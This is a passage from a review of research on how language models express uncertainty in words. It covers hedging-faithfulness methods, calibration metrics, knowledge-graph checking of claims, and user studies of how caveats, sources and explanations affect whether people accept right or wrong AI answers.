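Two other measures do separate the models. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.16 and the second 0.12. A more direct measure, AUROC, is how often a randomly chosen true claim sounds more certain than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.50 for the first model, no better than chance, and 0.81 for the second.

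Real models are often closer to the first. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated each model's confidence from repeated answers, then averaged it over all the sentences containing a given hedging phrase.

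The phrases' average confidence levels were close together. Within a dataset, their typical spread was 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and only 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so one phrase meant nearly the same as another. The meanings also shifted between subjects. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average from one dataset to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions, they were off by an average of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one.

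Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, largely because unhedged sentences counted as a separate category. Without that category, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can learn something from whether such a model includes a caveat, but very little more from whether it chooses "likely" or "possibly".

Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a prompt in the style of MetaFaith, and in all four the phrases became harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. MetaFaith's average scores of 0.63–0.69 are also below the 0.75 that uniform hedging would get. Some of MetaFaith's gain may therefore come from more hedging overall rather than better-placed hedging, but the summary score doesn't show how much.

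Some caveats are just evasive. Asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o mini replied that the author "is uncertain; it may refer to various works or authors". The expected answer was Alexandre Dumas. Nearly all of the 20 repeated answers were just as vague, so the method measured the model's confidence as 1.0. MetaFaith lists the answer as an example of poor alignment because it sounded hesitant (0.35) despite that confidence. But the model was only consistent in not answering, so a more decisive tone would have improved the alignment score without helping the reader.

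### Training a model to hedge

Another approach is to train the model on well-hedged examples. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It makes the training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. A program estimates the confidence of each answer from how many of the others don't contradict it.
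3. A table converts the confidence to a phrase, such as "possible" for 0.40–0.55 or "very likely" for 0.80–0.90.
4. A second language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't need correct answers because it aims to express the model's existing confidence without changing its beliefs. After training, the model can hedge in a single answer without repeated sampling.

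On PopQA, three open models scored 0.52–0.53 when not asked to express uncertainty, 0.55–0.59 when asked, and 0.71–0.79 after training. One of them, OLMo2 13B, did nearly as well on two other sets of trivia questions (0.76 and 0.77). A version that needs less compute, which adds a sentence such as "It is very likely" after the answer, scored 0.59–0.73 on PopQA. OLMo2 13B's accuracy fell slightly on all three sets, by at most 3.6 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can still be confidently wrong.

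The hedges are much more varied than a blanket caveat. In one example, the trained model writes that it is "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, but "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. The second answer is odd because it gives a name and then calls it unlikely, but readers can see that they shouldn't rely on the name.

The table handles the lowest confidence levels badly, converting any confidence of 0.1 or less to "impossible". The trained OLMo2 13B used that word in about a third of its PopQA answers. If a model gives ten different names in ten attempts, its confidence in each is low, but any one of them could still be right. "I'm guessing" would be accurate, whereas "it is impossible" is a new factual claim that may be false. The faithfulness score doesn't penalise this because both phrases express low confidence in the name.

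Models can also be trained on the confidence they state. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that this training shifted Llama 3 8B's stated confidence from high to low on wrong answers, rather than lowering it on every answer as a blanket caveat would.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

A third approach leaves the model alone and edits its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, aim at the truth rather than at the model's own confidence. (They also use the word "faithfulness", but for how well the wording fits whether the answer was right.)

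In the version that worked best, the model answers a question 20 times and a program groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group serves as the raw confidence, *c*. The program then corrects it with a formula called Platt scaling:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) + *b*

It learns *w* and *b* from questions with known answers. For instance, if answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the formula lowers 0.9 to about 0.6. Three language models have scored a list of hedging phrases for how confident each one sounds. The program picks the five phrases with scores closest to the corrected value, and another language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

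Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on exam questions (MMLU), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They fitted the program's correction on the first 30% of each set and tested it on the rest. The table gives averages over the five models. AUROC is again the chance that a right answer sounds more certain than a wrong one.

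| | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, no request | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| ECE, plain request for hedging | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ECE, rewritten | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, no request | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, plain request for hedging | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, rewritten | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

This is the most direct evidence here on whether asking for caveats improves factual calibration, and the effect is small. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the plain request changed ECE by no more than about 0.03, and in three of them it made ECE worse. The exception was Gemma 4 on MMLU, where ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.15, which accounts for the whole average gain on MMLU.

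Rewriting reduced ECE by 45–59%, but it did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On SQuAD 2.0, a right answer still sounded more certain than a wrong one only 59% of the time. Most of the improvement in ECE came from making overconfident models sound less confident in general.

This is even clearer in another version of the method, which takes its raw confidence from the wording of the original answer instead of from repeated answers. On SQuAD 2.0, that wording was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the correction had no useful signal. Rewriting still cut average ECE, the usual measure of calibration, by over 40%, from 0.32 to 0.18. But AUROC stayed at about chance (0.49), so readers couldn't use the caveats to tell which answers were wrong.

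The quality of the caveats therefore depends on the confidence signal behind them. The method can accept other signals, and a graph's verdict could in principle be one. Repeated sampling was the best of the three signals Yeh and colleagues tried, but it requires generating 20 answers for every one the user sees. Learning the correction also requires questions with known answers, though a correction learned on one dataset still reduced ECE on the other two.

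### Newer models and a direct comparison

Newer models score only moderately better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically had faithfulness scores of 0.5–0.7 in May 2026. A month later, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues gave three of them MetaFaith prompts in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. These figures use a revised summary score because the original was too sensitive to how a model's confidence was distributed.

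The same paper compares MetaFaith and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning with a new training method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). In RLMF, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence and gets a reward when the score matches the consistency of its repeated answers. It also gets rewards for correct answers and for factual calibration, so the training does use ground truth.

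The new element is that the model must also predict what share of its confidence scores will be close to the measured values. The program compares the prediction with the actual share:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer is more faithful than the average of the model's attempts, the program multiplies the answer's advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. A perfect prediction doubles that advantage, so the model learns most from faithful answers whose faithfulness it predicted well. Afterwards, a separate language model turns the confidence scores into ordinary hedging.

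The table shows averages over ten datasets for two small open models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| RLMF with rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

In this comparison, a good prompt did about as well as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, even though the tuning takes hours of computing. The tuning also lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17 percentage points, whereas Eikema and colleagues had found only small losses. One likely reason is that the ten datasets include mathematics and other tasks very unlike the trivia questions used for training. RLMF also used PopQA for training, but its gains carried over to all ten datasets.

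The comparison comes from RLMF's developers, who used their own versions of the rival methods, so the size of RLMF's lead needs an independent check. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the self-prediction step, also gave very different results across models. It reached 0.77 on Llama but only 0.51 on Qwen3, below the baseline.

With RLMF, both small models scored higher on faithfulness than GPT-5 did with a MetaFaith prompt. But GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for the more accurate small model.

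## Does a graph's verdict make caveats better calibrated?

A knowledge graph can provide an external signal for where to place caveats, unlike the methods described so far, which rely on the model itself. In the closest published experiment, graph evidence brought a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, but most of the improvement came from also telling the model how much to trust each piece of evidence. No published test seems to compare caveats triggered by a graph's flags with generic caveats on the same answers.

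### Errors the model doesn't doubt

Models are often wrong when they state complete certainty. *Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. The model stated 100% confidence in about 80% of its answers, but only about 60% of those were right. A system that added caveats only where the model expressed doubt would have left all of those errors unmarked.

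Letting a model answer "unknown" doesn't stop it from giving wrong verdicts. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged each option of multiple-choice medical questions as true, false or unknown. Working from memory, it chose "unknown" for 2% of the options and gave a wrong verdict on 10%.

A graph can catch such errors because its contents don't depend on how sure the model is. If a model gives Nicolas Chopin's date of birth as 17 June 1771 in all 20 attempts, Wikidata still has 15 April. The check fails only if the graph has the same wrong date.

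However, a conflict between the graph and the model doesn't show which is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* shows this with GRACE, a set of questions for which the researchers changed only the Wikidata facts that the model received. They tested AdaCAD, an existing method that measures how much the supplied facts shift the model's predictions and favours the facts more strongly as the shift grows. When the facts were wrong, the measure averaged 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly unaided and 0.367 on the others, so it carried almost no information about whether the model was right. On 267 questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer unaided, wrong facts led it to a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

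### Turning a verdict into a probability

A developer who wants calibrated caveats has to find out how often claims with each verdict are true. This means taking a sample of the model's claims, having people establish which are true, and counting. Suppose a sample of 100 claims gives these invented results:

| Verdict | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supported* | 60 | 58 | 97% |
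| *Contradicted* | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| *Not found* | 30 | 24 | 80% |

Of the 100 claims, 85 are true. Without the graph, a system could present every claim as 85% likely to be true. With the graph, it could give each claim a probability equal to the share of claims with the same verdict that are true. It could also misuse the graph by treating *not found* as a sign of error and calling those claims only 40% likely to be true. The table compares the three choices by Brier score and ECE (lower is better for both) and by AUROC (0.50 is chance).

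| Stated probability | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% for every claim | 0.128 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The share true for each verdict | 0.088 | 0 | 0.83 |
| The same, but 40% for *not found* | 0.136 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

The 0.088 is the sum of the squared errors in the three groups, divided by 100. The supported claims contribute 58 × 0.033² + 2 × 0.967² = 1.9, the contradicted ones 2.1 and the undecided ones 4.8, for a total of 8.8. Calling the undecided claims 40% likely doubles their contribution to 9.6, which makes the result worse than not using the graph. Any figure below about 44% would also make it worse than not using the graph. AUROC doesn't reveal the mistake because the three groups are still in the right order.

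About three quarters of the improvement from 0.128 to 0.088 comes from the ten contradicted claims. The undecided claims add almost nothing, because 80% is close to the overall 85%. If the system gave them 85% instead, the Brier score would rise by less than 0.001.

These shares apply only to the model that produced them. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment for a different model, using odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false):

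odds after the verdict = odds before × (share of true claims that get the verdict ÷ share of false claims that get it)

In the example, 3 of the 85 true claims and 7 of the 15 false ones are contradicted, so a contradiction multiplies the odds by 0.076. *Not found* multiplies them by 0.71 and *supported* by 5.1. If the graph and the checker behave the same way with other models, the probabilities would be:

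| Share of the model's claims that are true | *Supported* | *Not found* | *Contradicted* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 41% | 7% |
| 85% | 97% | 80% | 30% |
| 95% | 99% | 93% | 59% |

Giving an undecided claim a 40% chance of being true would be about right for a model that is wrong half the time. But if the model is 95% accurate, even most of the claims that the graph contradicts would be true.

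The same rule can combine a verdict with the model's confidence in a single claim. If the model's confidence in a date is 60% and the graph contradicts it, the probability that the date is correct falls to about 10%. At 99% confidence, it falls only to 88%. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Gemini's "100%" in the test by Lu and colleagues should have gone into the formula as about 60%. The calculation also assumes that the checker's error rate is the same whatever the model's confidence, which may not hold for obscure subjects. A program like the one built by Yeh and colleagues could then turn the final probability into wording.

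*Don't Pick a Winner* uses the same reasoning, and its system has a setting for how often the graph's facts are right. With this set to the true share, the system roughly matched or beat the best existing method at every mix of right and wrong facts, by up to 26 points (percentage of answers right minus percentage wrong). A developer would have to estimate that share. The advantage disappeared on questions the model couldn't answer correctly on its own, since it had no correct answer to weigh against the graph.

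### Graph evidence with a confidence score

Lu and colleagues tested whether giving a model information about how reliable its graph evidence is helps. In their system, DoublyCal, a small language model first proposes paths through the graph as evidence and gives each a confidence score. A larger model then uses the paths and scores to produce an answer and a confidence estimate for it.

The small model learns its scores from questions with known answers. For each path, a program counts how many of the entities at the end of it are right answers:

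score = (right entities + 0.5) ÷ (all entities reached + 1)

For the question "Who is Snoopy's brother?", the path "sibling of" leads to Spike and Belle. Only Spike is right, so the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.5. Adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike and raises the score to (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.75. The added 0.5 and 1 keep a path that reaches a single entity from scoring 0% or 100%. Without them, the final ECE on the WebQSP questions was 0.134 instead of 0.031. The same correction would suit the contradicted claims in the earlier example, where 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%.

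The larger model in the main experiments was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete. The most informative comparison used the same paths with and without their scores, on WebQSP and on MetaQA, a set of film questions that require one, two or three steps through a graph. The table shows ECE for the version of DoublyCal that also used reinforcement learning.

| Questions | No graph | Paths without scores | Paths with scores |
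|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.277 | 0.206 | 0.045 |
| MetaQA, one step | 0.344 | 0.164 | 0.067 |
| MetaQA, two steps | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.012 |
| MetaQA, three steps | 0.283 | 0.572 | 0.059 |

On WebQSP, the paths alone raised F1 from 44.6 to 75.8 but reduced ECE only modestly. Adding the scores barely changed accuracy (F1 of 76.7) but removed most of the remaining calibration error. On the three-step film questions, calibration was worse with unscored evidence than with no evidence.

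On the two-step questions, the problem must have been mostly underconfidence, although Lu and colleagues describe it as overconfidence. F1 there was 97.7 even without the scores, so the model had few errors to be overconfident about. It may have split 100% confidence among several correct answers. In a published example from another dataset, it gave two candidate answers confidences of 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.

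The scores weren't enough by themselves either. Using each path's score as the confidence in its answer, without the larger model, gave an ECE of 0.213 on WebQSP. On CWQ, which has harder questions, DoublyCal reduced ECE from 0.388 to 0.179, so stated confidence was still off by about 18 percentage points on average. DoublyCal also worked with other models, reducing average ECE from 0.294 to 0.076 across four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

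One of the paper's examples shows how these figures depend on the benchmark's labels. When asked where George W. Bush lived as a child, a rival system answered "Midland" with 100% confidence. Lu and colleagues present this as an overconfident error because the benchmark accepts only New Haven. The answer was correct, though, since Bush was born in New Haven but grew up mostly in Texas, including in Midland.

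DoublyCal also differs from a checker that flags finished claims. It scores short answers to questions from datasets built around the graph, so a *not found* verdict is rare. Its results are good evidence that a model needs information about how reliable its graph evidence is, but only indirect evidence about caveats.

### Confidence in medical answers

Ranjan and colleagues compared verdicts from memory with verdicts based on a graph. They took 1,000 questions from MedReason, a medical dataset, and had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each of the 3,996 options separately. In the graph condition, they gave the models a chain of reasoning built from paths in a medical knowledge graph and told them to use nothing else.

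| Model and evidence | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, memory | 87.8% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5, graph-based reasoning | 92.9% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, memory | 84.3% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, graph-based reasoning | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

With the graph-based reasoning, both models made about 60% fewer errors and chose "unknown" more often. The paper's plots also show a clearer gap in confidence between right and wrong verdicts. But Ranjan and colleagues report calibration figures only for the models' own knowledge and reasoning (for GPT-5.5 working from memory, an ECE of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.69), so the paper doesn't establish that the graph improved calibration.

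The accuracy gain also calls for some caution. MedReason built each chain of reasoning from a question and its answer, so the chain may give the answer away. The percentages also look higher than they would for whole questions, because calling every option false would be right about 75% of the time.

In a second experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote out its reasoning and used it to judge each option. If it marked any option "unknown", the system looked that option up in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical terms, and the model judged all the question's options again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

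The definitions may explain only part of the 4.2-point gain. The model had marked 95 options "unknown", and 64 of these ended up right, which accounts for 1.6 points. The rest must have come from other options in the same questions. The new instructions also told the model that exactly one option was correct, which would help by itself. A control without the definitions gained only 0.2 points, but it covered just 100 questions, of which probably no more than about ten were reconsidered.

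This design also misses many confident errors. Before any lookup, GPT-5.5 marked 2.4% of the options "unknown" and got 5.6% wrong. If it got an option wrong but didn't mark any option in that question "unknown", the system didn't look anything up. A checker that compares every claim with a graph can catch these errors when the graph contains the fact needed to check the claim.

### Confidence in a whole answer

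A reader may also want to know whether an entire answer is free of errors. In the invented example, each supported claim has a 97% chance of being true. If errors are independent, an answer with ten such claims has only about a 71% chance of containing no errors.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) applies this multiplication to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A language model takes the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims. It then attaches evidence from the record of the agent's run and labels that evidence as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A model estimates a probability for each small claim, and the program multiplies the probabilities. Despite its name, the method doesn't use a knowledge graph.

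In a test of 495 runs, building this structure and then asking for one overall confidence gave an ECE of 0.35. Scoring each claim separately and multiplying the scores reduced the ECE to 0.10. AUROC was 0.68, slightly below the 0.73 of a simpler prompt that only told the model to reason this way. Multiplying probabilities can only lower them, so part of the gain may come from lowering an overconfident model's confidence in general.

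### Separating the answer from its support

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) argues that a system should report graph support separately from its confidence in the answer. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It starts from a proof that no rule based on an incomplete graph alone can keep every true claim missing from the graph and also reject every false one.

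Their example is the question of when the baseball team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. Suppose the graph links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but has no triple for their 2014 win. The same graph could exist if 2014 were the wrong answer, so any rule that uses only the graph must treat "2014" the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. A better search can't help because the graph doesn't contain the information.

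The proof rules out certainty about a single undecided claim, but it doesn't rule out a calibrated probability. In the invented example, the 80% for *not found* came from people checking claims against other sources, which supplied information missing from the graph.

Instead of rejecting unsupported answers, Li and Song propose reducing their weight:

new weight = model's probability × e^(−λ × cost)

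The penalty is low when the graph supports an answer, higher when support is missing and highest when the graph contradicts it. λ sets how strongly the graph counts. Suppose a model gives 60% to an unsupported answer and 40% to a supported one. If λ is 1 and the penalties are 1 and 0 respectively, the weights become 0.22 and 0.40, or 36% and 64% after rescaling. An infinite penalty would permanently reduce the unsupported answer's weight to zero. Li and Song recommend a lower penalty for missing support where the graph's coverage is poor. The rescaled numbers still aren't calibrated probabilities, so a developer would have to compare them with actual outcomes.

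They conclude that a response should state the answer, its graph support and the remaining uncertainty separately. For Lou Seal, it might read: "2014. Wikidata confirms that Lou Seal is the Giants' mascot but has no entry for the championship. About 80% of answers like this are right." Calling the answer "verified with Wikidata" would overstate the check, while "probably 2014" wouldn't show which part the system had confirmed.

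Li and Song also give a condition for selective abstention, in which a system presents an answer as backed by the graph only if its score reaches a threshold θ, and otherwise declines to answer or labels the answer unverified. If the scores are calibrated, an answer with score *s* has a 1 − *s* chance of being wrong, so at most 1 − θ of the answers it presents as backed by the graph will be wrong.

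With a threshold of 90%, the system in the invented example would present only the 60 supported claims, of which 2 (3%) are false. With a threshold of 75%, it would also present the 30 undecided claims, and 8 of the 90 (9%) would be false. But if a developer reused these scores for the model that is right half the time, 16% of the supported claims would be false, more than the 10% that a 90% threshold is meant to allow.

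### The missing comparison

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing flagged caveats against generic ones. The researchers kept each model's answers fixed, rewrote only the explanations, and measured how well three other language models could then tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and 0.5 is chance.

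Rewriting explanations to sound uncertain raised the score by less than 0.02 in most settings. Hedging only the model's least confident answers was generally no better than hedging all of them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in the explanation, and a second model added notes to the claims Claude flagged. This raised the score for all three models on both sets of factual questions, by 0.03 to 0.09. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, but putting its explanations into plainer language produced half that gain. On the same questions, the notes raised Tulu 3.1 8B's score by 0.07, while changes of style raised it by less than 0.01.

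This is encouraging for outside checks, but the checker was a strong language model with no graph. The notes also gave the raters specific information about errors, which a plain caveat wouldn't. And Zhu and colleagues compared the raters with people only on mathematics problems.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle game in which an AI picks pieces from a description, and varied where the same hedge appeared. When the hedges were on moves the researchers knew to be wrong, and the descriptions were more precise, people accepted 36% of wrong moves, down from 78% with the AI's usual messages. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people's decisions didn't improve. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying wrong moves (AUROC of about 0.55).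 A graph's verdicts would probably identify errors better than the model's uncertainty did, but less reliably than the researchers could.

A direct test would take one set of answers, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false from sources other than the graph. Half of the answers would serve to measure the share of true claims under each verdict, and the other half to compare versions that differ only in their caveats:

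- no caveats
- the same caveat on every claim
- caveats based on the model's own confidence
- caveats based on the graph's verdict
- caveats based on both
- the verdict-based caveats shuffled at random among the claims

The shuffled version has the same number of caveats in the same words, so any advantage of the unshuffled version must come from where the caveats are placed. Raters would judge how likely each claim sounds, and the researchers would compute Brier scores and AUROC from those judgments. They should report contradicted and undecided claims separately, because the contradicted claims could easily account for nearly all of the gain.

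If the real gain over a uniform caveat were as large as in the invented example, a few hundred independent claims would be enough to detect it. The gain over caveats based on the model's own confidence is probably smaller, and detecting a difference a quarter as large would take about 16 times as many claims.

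## Do flags and caveats help readers judge what to believe?

Readers may ignore a well-placed caveat or be misled by a misplaced one. Experiments show that links, explanations and labels attached to an answer change what people accept, but many of them make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Most of these experiments didn't use flags from a knowledge graph, so they provide only indirect evidence about such flags.

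### Appropriate reliance and self-reported trust

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Measuring it requires comparing the share of right answers readers accept with the share of wrong answers they accept. A reader who accepts everything scores 100% on both, so the gap is zero. The wider the gap, the better readers can tell right answers from wrong ones.

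Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust the system, but trust can change without changing what people believe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which an intervention lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of false AI statements on their reasoning. Preference ratings like those for DataGemma have a similar weakness, since people can prefer a wrong answer.

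*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a better measure. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies, then measured how much these influenced the work participants handed in.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented model, "Theta", that was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave Theta's answer as their own.

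| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +3 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Even so, participants accepted two thirds of the wrong answers, and sources made them more confident in their final answers whether Theta was right or wrong.

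For a graph checker, this favours a link to the relevant Wikidata entry over a paragraph arguing that the claim is true. But the sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a checker linked to the wrong entry, such as one for a different person named Chopin, the link might only make a false claim look better supported.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so the difference could come from the questions themselves. Still, the result is some reason to print the graph's date beside the model's when they conflict, so that readers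 can see the contradiction.

Sources can also raise trust without anyone reading them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones, and some had random ones taken from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than those with none.

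Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the difference of 0.13 is probably too small to distinguish from chance given the published standard errors. Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, and answers with random citations that participants had checked were trusted no more than answers without citations. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. The study didn't measure whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

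### Showing evidence or giving a second opinion

A checker can show readers the evidence it found, or it can have a language model explain the verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared similar options with 162 people. Each participant judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The acceptance rates below are implied by the published averages.

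| Support | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the answering AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

The paragraphs saved time, and readers told right answers from wrong ones about as well with them as with the article. The gap was about 65 points in both cases, but under 40 with the AI explanation. The AI explanation had a very large effect on how well readers caught wrong answers, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.18 compared with the article and 1.78 compared with the paragraphs. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people, and 0.8 is usually considered large.) Trust was highest in the group that missed the most errors, which is another reason not to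 use trust as a measure of reliance.

Most of this didn't show up in overall accuracy, which was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation. Those differences weren't statistically significant. Because most answers were right, people could score well by accepting nearly everything. The same would be true of a fairly accurate chatbot, so a test of flags needs to report results for wrong answers separately.

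The explanations were also unusually persuasive. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its output sometimes included objections. Participants, however, read that "a different AI will check the answer". A checker that gave honest reasons might do better, but the experiment shows what can happen when readers think an answer has been checked.

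A triple is more like the retrieved paragraphs than the AI explanation, so showing (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, 15 April 1771) is probably safer than showing a model-written argument for the date. A bare triple may not be enough for more complicated claims. When the answers were lists or summaries, people judged them most accurately with the whole article, less accurately with the retrieved paragraphs, and least accurately with the AI explanation.

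In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether arguments on both sides work better than a one-sided explanation. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. There were 25 participants in each of the five conditions, and each participant judged eight answers.

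| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Argument for it | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues report figures in which the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments on both sides did, although they conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped. The two-sided arguments made people reject more wrong answers, while the full reasoning made them accept more right ones.

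The study also defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was 41% with two-sided arguments, 42–44% with the other explanations, and 47% with no explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so its standard error is around 5 points, and the study reports no significance tests for its main results. The study tentatively supports listing evidence on both sides of a contradicted claim, but it isn't strong evidence that explanations in general create false trust.

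### Uncertainty wording, confidence labels and highlights

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted and relied on answers, and the effect depended heavily on the phrase. Irons and colleagues cite similar evidence that first-person hedges lower trust and make users more accurate.

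In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested labels in a much larger experiment, showing each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most saw a cue of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence about how much sources agreed. The researchers assigned these cues regardless of whether the answer was right.

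On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a high-confidence cue averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence cue averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the cue affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The cue's effect didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers. A confidence label therefore seems to shift belief slightly whether or not the answer is correct, which helps only if the label appears on the right claims, as in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues.

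Highlighting can mark the doubtful words instead of the whole answer. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which colouring text by its estimated factuality made answers easier to validate and raised trust. In another, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. A checker with many false alarms can be expected to produce the same trade-off.

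Highlights can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and those who saw the supporting facts highlighted took nearly 25% less time. But faster checking can be less accurate. The AI explanations tested by Irons and colleagues were the fastest form of support and led people to miss the most errors.

### Do readers take unflagged text as verified?

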